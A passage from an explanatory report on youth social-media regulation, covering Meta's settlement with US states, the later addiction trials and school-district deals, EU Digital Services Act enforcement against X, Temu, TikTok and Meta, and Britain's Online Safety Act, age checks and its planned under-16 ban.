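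Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee who had surveyed Instagram users about unwanted sexual advances, testified at the Oakland trial. He called the settlement a significant milestone but warned parents not to treat it as an "all clear". King said it leaves some features alone, including infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings such cases, objected that the settlement relies too heavily on parents to supervise their children and leaves in place default algorithms designed to keep children on the app. The privacy group EPIC wanted action on the data practices behind the feeds (EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026)).

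Jain's objection is strongest on the feed, because teenagers have to choose the chronological version and most people keep the default settings. But the time limits apply unless someone changes them, and teenagers can't do that themselves. A child who would otherwise spend five hours a day on Instagram will notice the difference even if no parent ever opens the settings.

Calvert (2026) answers such complaints in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, by saying that voluntary settlements are compromises, which rarely satisfy advocacy groups with a mission. That is a fair point, but Meta and the states also made this compromise before the court had decided whether Meta broke the law. Asking a judge to approve the changes was not a legal admission that law enforcers can regulate Meta's design, although Hinkle argued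 that it was. A company can agree to a limit that no court could have forced on it, and TikTok can still argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the features Meta has given up.

### The money, and the tobacco comparison

Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, and a net profit of about $60 billion. The guaranteed $12 billion equals roughly ten weeks of that profit, and the full $17.1 billion would equal a little over three months. The guaranteed sum is 6 percent of revenue, less than the 9 percent that the Federal Trade Commission took in 2019. A loss of that size will concern a board but does not endanger the company.

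The District of Columbia's attorney general called Meta's settlement the largest state consumer-protection settlement in history outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s (DC Office of the Attorney General's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026)), and many commentators spoke of social media's "Big Tobacco moment". In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, about twelve times the most Meta might pay, before adjusting for inflation.

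For about four decades, the tobacco companies refused to settle with individual smokers and won almost every case, until the states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers and company documents became public. The social media companies lost the first individual case to reach a verdict and have been settling since. They settled sooner than the tobacco companies did, even though the medical evidence against them is far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

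There is less reason to expect the same results for users. After the 1998 agreement, cigarette makers raised their prices to cover the payments. Teenagers are especially likely to smoke less when cigarettes cost more, because they have little money. The share of American high-school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, though higher taxes and anti-smoking advertising also helped. Instagram is free, so Meta's payments won't discourage anyone from using it. Any benefit to users has to come from the changes to the apps or from how the states spend the money.

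States can spend Meta's payments on after-school programmes and young people's mental health, among other things. The tobacco precedent is discouraging, because the 1998 agreement did not require states to spend the money on preventing smoking, and most spent very little of it that way. The agreement was better on disclosure, because it required the companies to put millions of pages of internal documents online, and researchers have used them ever since. The reports on Meta's compliance are confidential.

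Cigarette makers also worried about competitors that had not signed their agreement. The agreement let them pay less if they lost enough of the market to those companies, and it encouraged states to pass laws that made those companies pay too. Meta's $5 billion condition addresses the same problem, but only one company signed at the start.

### Later trials, and the schools

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that the settlement would not "stop the bleeding" from Meta's other lawsuits. Claims by individuals and school districts continued, though the companies have kept them from reaching juries.

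The second individual trial in Los Angeles, due in July 2026, never took place. Days before it would have started, the plaintiff, a Florida teenager who said he had begun using social media at about eight, settled with TikTok, Snap and Google and dropped his claims against Meta. The court then scheduled a joint trial for two young women, Kadence, 18, from Mississippi, and Shawna, 16, from Illinois. They blamed features including endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of how many days in a row two friends have sent each other pictures.

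TikTok and YouTube settled with both plaintiffs weeks before the trial. Meta followed on 30 October, during jury selection. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, just before opening statements were due. All the terms are confidential (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, told CBS News that he believed the jury would have found the companies' conduct "reprehensible" (*Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

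Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, thinks the company settled because it feared what its internal documents would reveal. It is equally plausible that Snap wanted to avoid a second large verdict, which would raise the cost of resolving the thousands of claims still waiting. Avoiding that could be worth paying one plaintiff much more than her case alone would justify. K.G.M.'s remains the only individual verdict in the Los Angeles cases, and it is under appeal, so it is weak evidence of how juries in general view the evidence. The private settlements have produced no public change to any app.

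The first school district chosen for trial also settled. Breathitt County, in rural eastern Kentucky, accused the companies of addicting its students and leaving its schools to deal with the consequences. In May 2026, weeks before the trial date, Meta agreed to pay the district $9 million, Snap and ByteDance (TikTok's owner) agreed to pay $8 million each, and Google agreed to pay $2.01 million.

Boninger (2026) obtained the Google agreement through a public records request and analyzed it in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, published by the National Education Policy Center. The district, which had accused Google of negligently harming its students, accepted a sum of money and gave up any claim, present or future, arising from its students' use of Google's products. The waiver also covers Search, Chromebooks and the company's AI service for schools, none of which had been part of the lawsuit. Boninger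 also found clauses that tie the district more closely to Google's products, and advises other districts to refuse such terms.

On 20 November Bloomberg News reported that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay the school districts about $3 billion. More than 1,600 districts have sued, according to Boninger, so the average would be a little under $1.9 million each, close to what Breathitt received from Google. The judge would have to approve the deal, and a majority of the districts would have to join it. If YouTube only pays money, the deal will not trigger Meta's extra $5 billion or its stricter limits, because those also require rivals to accept equivalent restrictions on teenagers' use. The next school case, brought by a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in February 2027.

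## The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has given users of every age in the European Union the right to a feed without personalisation since August 2023. Meta's settlement requires it to offer one to American teenagers by late December 2026. A plaintiff in Los Angeles has to show that Instagram helped to make her ill, but under the act the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has to show only that a company did not properly assess a risk or do enough to reduce it. European regulators can therefore intervene before scientists agree on how much harm a feed does. Even so, the Commission did not reach its first findings on addictive design until 2026, and they are still preliminary.

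### From the 2000 directive to the act

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 set the EU's first common rules on users' posts. Under it, a company that stores other people's material is not liable for illegal items it doesn't know about, as long as it removes them promptly once it finds out. This is close to the distributor rule that Kenneth Zeran unsuccessfully asked the Fourth Circuit to apply. The directive also barred governments from making companies monitor everything their users posted. But it did not specify how a user should report a post, how fast the company had to answer, or what it owed to someone whose lawful post it had deleted.

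Germany tried to fill some of these gaps. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government that they would deal with most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In a government-backed test in early 2017, YouTube deleted 90 percent of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. That June the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. From January 2018, platforms with at least two million users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within a week, or risk fines of up to €50 million.

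Critics expected the companies to delete anything that drew a complaint, since the German law punished them for leaving up illegal posts but not for removing lawful ones. But in the first half of 2018, YouTube removed only 27 percent of the items reported under the law, and Twitter 11 percent. Neither company was deleting everything reported, though these rates don't show how many of the deletions were correct. Facebook counted complaints about only 1,704 items, compared with more than 200,000 each at YouTube and Twitter, because its complaint form was hard to find. In July 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million, about 20 minutes of its revenue, for under-reporting complaints.

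France and Austria drafted similar laws, and companies might have had to follow 27 sets of national rules. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a text in April 2022 and signed it that October. The process took 22 months, which was quick for the EU, whose data protection law had taken more than four years. The largest platforms had to comply from late August 2023 and other services from February 2024. Germany then repealed most of NetzDG.

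### How the duties grow with a company's size

The act keeps the directive's liability rule and its ban on general monitoring, and adds duties that depend on the type of service. Each type in this table also has the duties of the types above it.

| Type of service | Main duties added |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary, such as an internet access provider | Name a contact for the authorities; report on content moderation |
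| Hosting service | Let people report illegal material; give reasons for removing or restricting posts |
| Online platform, except small firms | Handle appeals; avoid deceptive design; explain how recommendations work; protect minors |
| Very large online platform | Assess and reduce systemic risks; pay for audits; offer a feed without profiling; publish a database of advertisements; give researchers data |

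A very large online platform is one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Its most important duty is the systemic risk assessment required by Article 34. At least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect, the company must examine the risks its service creates. These include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to public health, children or people's well-being. The company must consider how its recommender system contributes to each risk. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, and gives changes to the recommender system as an example.

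Under Article 37, an outside auditor chosen and paid by the company checks its compliance every year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, and the company must respond to any recommendations. The company publishes its risk assessments and audits some months later and may remove confidential passages.

Article 38 requires each recommender system to have at least one version that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as interests or behaviour. This version need not be chronological or the default. Article 28 requires platforms open to children to give those children a high level of privacy, safety and security, and bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Article 40 gives qualified researchers access to public posts and similar data.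 It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request access to the companies' internal data, but the detailed rules for those requests only took effect in October 2025.

The Commission supervises the very large platforms and consults the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, almost exactly the sum it guaranteed to the American states. If a company disobeys a decision, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or roughly $28 million a day for Meta.

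### The case against X

The case against X was the first to end in a fine. The chronology below comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a 183-page document marked for restricted circulation that appeared on the US House Judiciary Committee's website in January 2026.

The Commission designated the service as a very large online platform in April 2023, and its duties began on 28 August. X missed that day's deadline for its first risk assessment and delivered it on 14 September, after the Commission had written to ask about its risks. On 18 December the Commission opened formal proceedings. Its staff tested X's systems, interviewed researchers and others, met the company four times and sent it a series of written questions. On 12 July 2024 they issued preliminary findings of three breaches:

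- X sold its blue check mark, which Twitter had used for accounts whose identity it had checked, to anyone who paid, and still labelled those accounts "verified".
- Its public database of advertisements was slow and hard to search.
- It obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data, through narrow eligibility rules, delays, and terms that forbade them to collect the data themselves.

X had until 9 August 2024 to reply, but received two extensions and replied on 26 September. Its lawyers spent five days in a guarded data room reading the Commission's file. The Commission issued its decision more than 14 months later, on 5 December 2025. In between, it recorded little activity on the case beyond letters, X's audit reports and questions about a change in the company's ownership. In February 2025 X wrote to ask for a response to its arguments. The extensions account for only seven weeks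 of an investigation that lasted almost two years, so X's use of its procedural rights explains little of the delay.

The Commission fined X €45 million for the check marks, €35 million for the advertising database and €40 million for obstructing researchers, €120 million in all. It set the amounts without a formula, weighing how serious the breaches were, how many people they affected and how long they had lasted (at least 27 months). It also reduced the fines because the law was new and nobody had yet been penalised under it. X had argued that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover should count towards the 6 percent limit. The Commission held that the turnover of everything Elon Musk controls should count, though it noted that the fines would also have been within 6 percent of the turnover of X's own holding company. That turnover must therefore have been at least €2 billion.

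Since the fine, X has relabelled paying accounts as "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the other two breaches. The plan includes better search tools for advertisements and free, faster data access for researchers. The Board for Digital Services had judged the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan, so by January 2027 researchers may get the access they were due in August 2023, almost three and a half years late.

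X appealed against the fine in February 2026. The Commission has not finished the rest of its 2023 investigation, which includes how X assesses and reduces the risks of its service. In early 2026 it opened another investigation, into sexualised deepfake images of women and children that X's chatbot, Grok, had generated. The act's general duties thus let the Commission investigate a product that hardly existed when the EU wrote the law.

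### Fines, commitments and preliminary findings

The table lists the main cases up to 3 December 2026. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company may still persuade the Commission to drop.

| Company | Subject | Opened | Latest reported step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rewards for using TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Withdrawal accepted, August 2024 | Binding commitment |
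| X | Check marks, advertising database, researchers' access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Decision, under appeal |
| TikTok | Advertising database | February 2024 | Changes accepted, December 2025 | Binding commitment |
| Temu | Risk assessment | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Decision |
| Meta | Tools for reporting posts and appealing | April 2024 | Changes accepted, November 2026 | Binding commitment |
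| Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access | 2024 | Findings, October 2025 | Preliminary |
| TikTok | Addictive design | February 2024 | Findings, February 2026 | Preliminary |
| Meta | Addictive design | May 2024 | Findings, by mid-July 2026 | Preliminary |
| TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | February 2024 | Findings, July 2026 | Preliminary |
| TikTok | "Rabbit hole" effect of its feed | February 2024 | Findings, November 2026 | Preliminary |
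| Meta | Scam advertisements | April 2024 | Findings, December 2026 | Preliminary |

The completed cases mostly concern transparency and tools for users. The cases about how feeds affect people are all still preliminary, except for the TikTok Lite case, in which the company conceded quickly.

Temu is a Chinese shopping site, not a social network, but its case established how thorough a risk assessment has to be. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company had relied on general information about online shopping and greatly underestimated how often Europeans would encounter illegal goods. Testers who bought products anonymously for the Commission found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had detachable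 parts that could choke a child. Temu had also failed to examine how its recommender system might spread such products. The Commission decided the case 19 months after opening it. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reported that the fine was the largest under the act so far, and that officials described the 6 percent limit as a maximum, not a target.

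In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and a highly personalised feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable endless scrolling over time and introduce effective breaks. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). By July the Commission had also made a finding about addictive designs on Instagram and Facebook,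 according to a headline listed in EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's American settlement does not restrict endless scrolling, so a final European decision against Meta could go further.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 deals most directly with a recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Commission officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had taken such action against an engagement-based feed before (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

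The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as clips of people showing everything they eat in a day. One such clip does little harm, but officials argued that hundreds or thousands in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. The investigators could observe what the feed showed, so they did not need the exact algorithm.

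The Commission considers TikTok's tools for breaking up these runs of similar videos ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok had included some of the risks in its own assessments, but the Commission accuses the company of not analysing them properly or adopting suitable safeguards. The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos according to what users explicitly say they want, and to rely less on signals such as how long they watch.

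TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop companies from designing around them. Such tests can establish what a feed shows and whether the "not interested" button works, but not whether the videos made anyone ill. Claims about illness have to rest on expert opinion and disputed research about social media and mental health. TikTok can still argue that its measures are proportionate to that evidence.

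TikTok may itself hold better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after his feed showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal review found that he was in a control group of about a tenth of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Under the act, the Commission can demand the results of such comparisons.

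### Four assessments of the same scam risk

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect people from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These advertisements often use AI-generated or altered footage to make it seem that a public figure grew rich from an investment, and they lead to a page that asks for the victim's payment details. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) estimates that millions of these advertisements drew billions of views in the EU.

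Meta had identified the risk, but the Commission found that it stayed "largely unchanged" through the company's first four annual assessments, the first of which was due in 2023. Under Article 35, Meta is supposed to act on each assessment, but the Commission's preliminary view is that it lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk and did not give users adequate tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks.

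Scammers change their methods when a company blocks them, so Meta might have to work harder each year to keep the number of victims steady. A constant level of risk therefore doesn't prove that Meta did nothing. But the suggested measures are ordinary, and Meta has a financial reason to act slowly. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too broad. If it was roughly correct, the maximum fine under the act would be less than one year of revenue from these advertisements.

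The Commission was slow too. Meta had to send it the same assessments, but the Commission took two years and seven months from opening the case in April 2024 to reach a preliminary finding. Meta can now examine the file and reply, and the Board for Digital Services will give its opinion. If the next stage takes as long as it did for Temu, the decision will come in the autumn of 2027, after Meta's fifth assessment is due. At the pace of the X case, it will come around May 2028. After the decision against it, X had more than a year to propose and carry out its corrections, so on the same timetable users might not see the full changes until 2029.

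Meta could shorten the process by offering binding commitments, as it did over its reporting tools. In October 2025, the European Commission accused Meta of making it too hard to report illegal posts and to challenge its moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Thirteen months later, the Commission accepted Meta's promise to change both. Even this quicker route took two years and seven months from the opening of the case.

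### What European users have noticed

The fastest result came from TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The act requires a risk assessment before such a feature is launched, and TikTok had not done one. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to order the rewards suspended. TikTok suspended them two days later. The case ended in August, after 105 days, with a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. However, the rewards were easy to give up because they were new and limited to two countries, whereas endless scrolling is part of how the main app works everywhere.

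Meta's commitments should also make reporting a post much easier. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that people would no longer have to click "up to 20 times" to flag illegal content on Meta's apps, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). The commitments are legally binding and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content* (2026). European regulators and American plaintiffs have both found reporting tools easier to challenge than ranking formulas. In the United States, the only claim to survive Section 230 in the November 2026 trafficking case concerned a reporting tool.

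Teenagers have seen fewer advertisements based on their browsing and viewing habits. TikTok stopped showing personalised advertising to Europeans aged 13 to 17 in the summer of 2023, before its duties under the Act began. That summer it also introduced a feed without profiling, which shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. This feed does not adapt to one person's weaknesses, but it still promotes whatever draws the most engagement from other users.

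There is little public data on how many Europeans use these alternatives. In the 2023 experiment on X, about a quarter of users already had the chronological feed, but X makes it easy to find, with a tab at the top of the screen. Meta's version was harder to keep, because Facebook and Instagram went back to the personalised feed when a user closed and reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued over this, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal. The suit usefully supplemented the Commission's work by producing a ruling on the right to a different feed while the Commission was still investigating what the usual feeds do.

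In the US experiments, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on hostility between parties, and nobody has measured whether Europe's optional feeds improve teenagers' mental health. The Commission now seems to regard a choice of feeds as too weak a protection for children. In September 2026 it proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

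The yearly audits show less about whether users are safer, because they mostly test whether a company has carried out its legal duties, and a company can meet many of those by having a suitable process. X cited its audit's conclusions when it defended its advertising database, but the Commission still found a breach. At Meta, a scam risk persisted across four annual assessments despite the audits. Auditors may have prompted improvements that never led to a dispute, so these cases don't show that audits are worthless. But an audit report is weak evidence that anything changed for users unless it includes measurements such as how many scam advertisements people saw.

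### Paper compliance and slow enforcement

A law built on self-assessment can produce a lot of paperwork and little else. Virkkunen addressed this worry when she announced the Temu fine, saying that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The fine gives companies a reason to look for evidence about their own services instead of copying general statements about the industry, but it can't ensure that they act on what they find.

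X argued during its case that the Commission created bad incentives by using a company's risk assessment against it. The concern is reasonable, because TikTok described some of the dangers of its feed in its own reports and the Commission then accused it of doing too little about them. A company's lawyers might conclude that describing risks vaguely is safer. But Temu was vague and paid €200 million, so neither approach is safe unless the company also reduces the risk.

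The Commission responds to complaints about slowness by saying that fines are a poor measure of success. On the day it fined X, it accepted TikTok's commitments on its advertising database, seven months after the Commission's preliminary findings. TikTok promised to show each advertisement in full, as it appears in users' feeds, and to update the database faster (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). A senior official contrasted the two cases and said the main goal was "to see platforms comply" (Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository*).

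Cooperation brings quicker results, but it doesn't explain why the cases about feeds took so long to reach even a first finding. Officials told Martin they had spent two and a half years building the means to investigate. Some of that work won't need repeating, and they are now looking at rabbit holes on other platforms, so later cases may go faster. The first companies to face an untested law also have good reason to contest every point, and a careless decision could fail in court and set the whole effort back.

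### The charge of censorship and the dispute with Washington

Donald Trump described the fine on X as censorship. A few weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, who had been the EU commissioner in charge of the act. Neither of the first two fines, on X and Temu, punished a company for leaving up a user's post. X could have complied with all three rules it broke without deleting anything, and officials stressed that the rabbit-hole case is not about removing videos either.

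The critics have a stronger argument about the parts of the act that the Commission has not yet enforced with a fine. Article 34 covers harm to "civic discourse", which could describe much lawful political argument. A platform that risks losing 6 percent of its turnover may quietly reduce the reach of controversial posts, and their authors might never know why. Breton gave the critics an example in August 2024, when he published a letter to Musk hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The letter warned Musk about the spread of harmful content and reminded him of X's duties under the act. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the timing or wording with his colleagues.

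The act contains protections against this. It treats damage to free expression as a systemic risk, and it gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes a post or restricts its visibility. Americans had no comparable legal right when Facebook wrongly removed their posts. The rabbit-hole case will still raise a hard question, because a regulator is objecting to how often a company shows people lawful videos. In the United States, *Moody* might protect some of the company's choices about what to show as its own expression. European law gives more room to restrict expression for health reasons, provided the restriction is proportionate.

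On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's appeal at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that Brett Shumate, who heads the department's civil division, accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" and of pursuing American companies that do not operate in its jurisdiction. X serves tens of millions of people in Europe every month, so its service is clearly subject to European law. The objection is stronger against the Commission's decision to hold Musk and his American holding companies jointly liable for the fines. The Commission argues that a local subsidiary can't change a product if its owner in the United States makes the decisions. The court's ruling on this point will affect how large a fine the Commission can impose on any platform owned by a larger business.

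The US government can also apply economic pressure. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, and the EU has been negotiating with Washington to soften the tariffs it already faces. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens and that he did not expect the X case to affect the tariff talks. The French government backed the fine and described compliance as "not optional but obligatory" in the Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025). In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, took the fine as proof that the law could "bite" despite political pressure.

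The Commission has not stopped enforcing the act against American companies, since it issued its findings on Meta's scam advertisements ten weeks after the Justice Department intervened. But pressure could still make fines smaller or investigations longer, which outsiders would find hard to detect. The unfinished part of the X investigation will have been open for three years on 18 December 2026. It is both the most politically sensitive part and the most complicated, so either pressure or complexity could explain the delay.

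## Youth-safety laws and school phone bans in Britain and the United States

A British coroner examined a feed full of lawful but depressing posts four years before the European Commission accused TikTok over its "rabbit holes". Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, took her own life in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He also found that algorithms had led her to binge on such material, some of which she had never asked to see. A Meta executive told the inquest that most of the posts had been safe for teenagers. A Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe at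 the time, and apologised.

An inquest establishes how one person died, so Walker's finding says little about teenagers in general. It is evidence of a rare, severe harm.

Britain began preparing a law well before the inquest. Molly's father, Ian Russell, told her story publicly in January 2019, and within weeks Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. That April the government published a white paper (a formal statement of planned legislation) proposing a duty of care for online companies. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, under the fourth prime minister to hold office since the white paper. The communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote detailed codes and consulted on them before the duties towards children took effect on 25 July 2025, six years and three months after the white paper and seven years and eight months after Molly's death.

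### The duty of care and Ofcom's powers

The idea of a duty of care comes from laws on workplace safety, under which an employer must look for dangers and take reasonable steps against them before anybody gets hurt. For a service that children are likely to use, the Online Safety Act turns this into a sequence of tasks:

1. Assess how likely children are to meet each kind of harmful material, and how the service's features, including its recommender system, add to the risk.
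2. Prevent children of any age from encountering the worst lawful material, which means pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
3. Protect children in age groups at risk from other material, such as bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts.
4. Keep records and repeat the assessment when the service changes.

A service that allows the worst material must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. Ticking an "I am over 18" box doesn't qualify. Ofcom's code also tells services with risky recommender systems to keep such material out of children's feeds. A company may choose other measures if it can show they meet the duty.

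Ofcom can demand information, prosecute some failures to supply it, and fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is more. For Meta the maximum would be about $20 billion. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to stop dealing with a site. It does not rule on individual posts.

The fines so far have been far smaller. Ofcom issued the first in October 2025, fining the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. Most of the larger fines resulted from Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which it opened that January. Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million in December 2025. It fined the operator of another site, Fapello, £630,000 in July 2026 (McGrady, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000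 for AV 'Failings'*, 2026). In September 2026 it fined a provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information, and the site introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). None of these companies runs the kind of feed that Molly Russell used.

Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that Ofcom finds it particularly hard to recover fines from foreign sites with no British assets (*Online Safety Act*, 2026). He also wrote that Ofcom can start the court process for blocking a site only while the site is breaking its duties. A site can therefore shut out British visitors, leave its fine unpaid and reopen later, and Ofcom can't seek a blocking order over the debt alone. Griffiths suggested closing this gap and giving Ofcom a power to order urgent interim action without waiting for a court.

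### What age checks changed

Age checks immediately reduced Pornhub's British traffic. Similarweb, which estimates website visits, put the fall at 47 percent between 24 July and 8 August 2025. Aylo, Pornhub's owner, later put it at 77 percent.

Some of those visitors still reached the same sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a person's traffic through a computer elsewhere and can make a viewer in Leeds appear to be in Amsterdam. According to Ofcom, about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps in Britain before the checks began, more than 1.4 million at the peak in mid-August, and about 900,000 by November. Other visitors went to sites that ignored the law. The Washington Post examined 90 of the largest pornography sites and found 14 without checks, all of which had gained British visitors.

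These numbers count adults and children together, and many adults would rather use a VPN than show a pornography site their face. A 47 percent fall in visits could therefore mean a large or small fall in children's exposure. The checks probably do stop younger children from stumbling on pornography by accident, since a nine-year-old is unlikely to have a VPN running, but a determined 16-year-old can get around them in several ways. Even the compliance of Pornhub, the best-known site, is uncertain. In late September 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether its checks meet the required standard.

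Privacy campaigners object that a law aimed at children makes adults identify themselves to read or watch lawful material. They also fear leaks, with some reason. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's records, including images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent the images to contest a decision about their age. Some platforms have also been overcautious, and in the first weeks of the checks they hid news about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who had not proved their age. Defenders of the law reply that a separate firm can estimate a user's age from an image of their face, delete the image and tell the platform only whether the user is old enough. That would reduce the danger if every firm did this, but users cannot check whether a firm does.

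### Britain's turn to an age limit

The children's duties had been in force for less than a year when the government decided they were not enough. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a ban on social media for under-16s. Ministers ran a consultation from March to May, and DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026) announced the policy on 15 June. According to the culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026), nine in ten parents supported a ban, and two-thirds of young people thought under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these proportions are a weaker guide to opinion than a random survey.

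The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and both Houses still have to approve them (EconoTimes, *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16*, 2026). If they do, from 26 May 2027 covered services must stop under-16s from having accounts. The plan follows Australia's model, but DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) defines the services by their design. A service is covered if users can see other people's content and it either has an infinite feed or combines persuasive features, such as recommendations or visible likes, with prominent ways to interact. The department expects this to include YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and Discord, but not messaging apps. Ofcom will publish the list in May. The government also plans overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds, which they will be able to switch off.

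Like Meta's American settlement, the age limit depends on knowing how old users are. The fact sheet says that many adults won't need a new check, for instance because they have a linked credit card or an account more than 16 years old. Account age will help long-standing Facebook users, but it can't yet help anyone on TikTok because the platform is less than 16 years old.

The ban also goes further than the science supports. Ministers did not wait for the Bradford trial, which was meant to fill a gap that their own expert panel had found in the research. Someone who accepts Haidt and Rausch's argument that failing to act on a real harm is worse than acting on a false alarm will think ministers were right not to wait. Britain spent seven years on a law about risk assessment, then went from a consultation to regulations for a ban in nine months.

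### The American age line of 13

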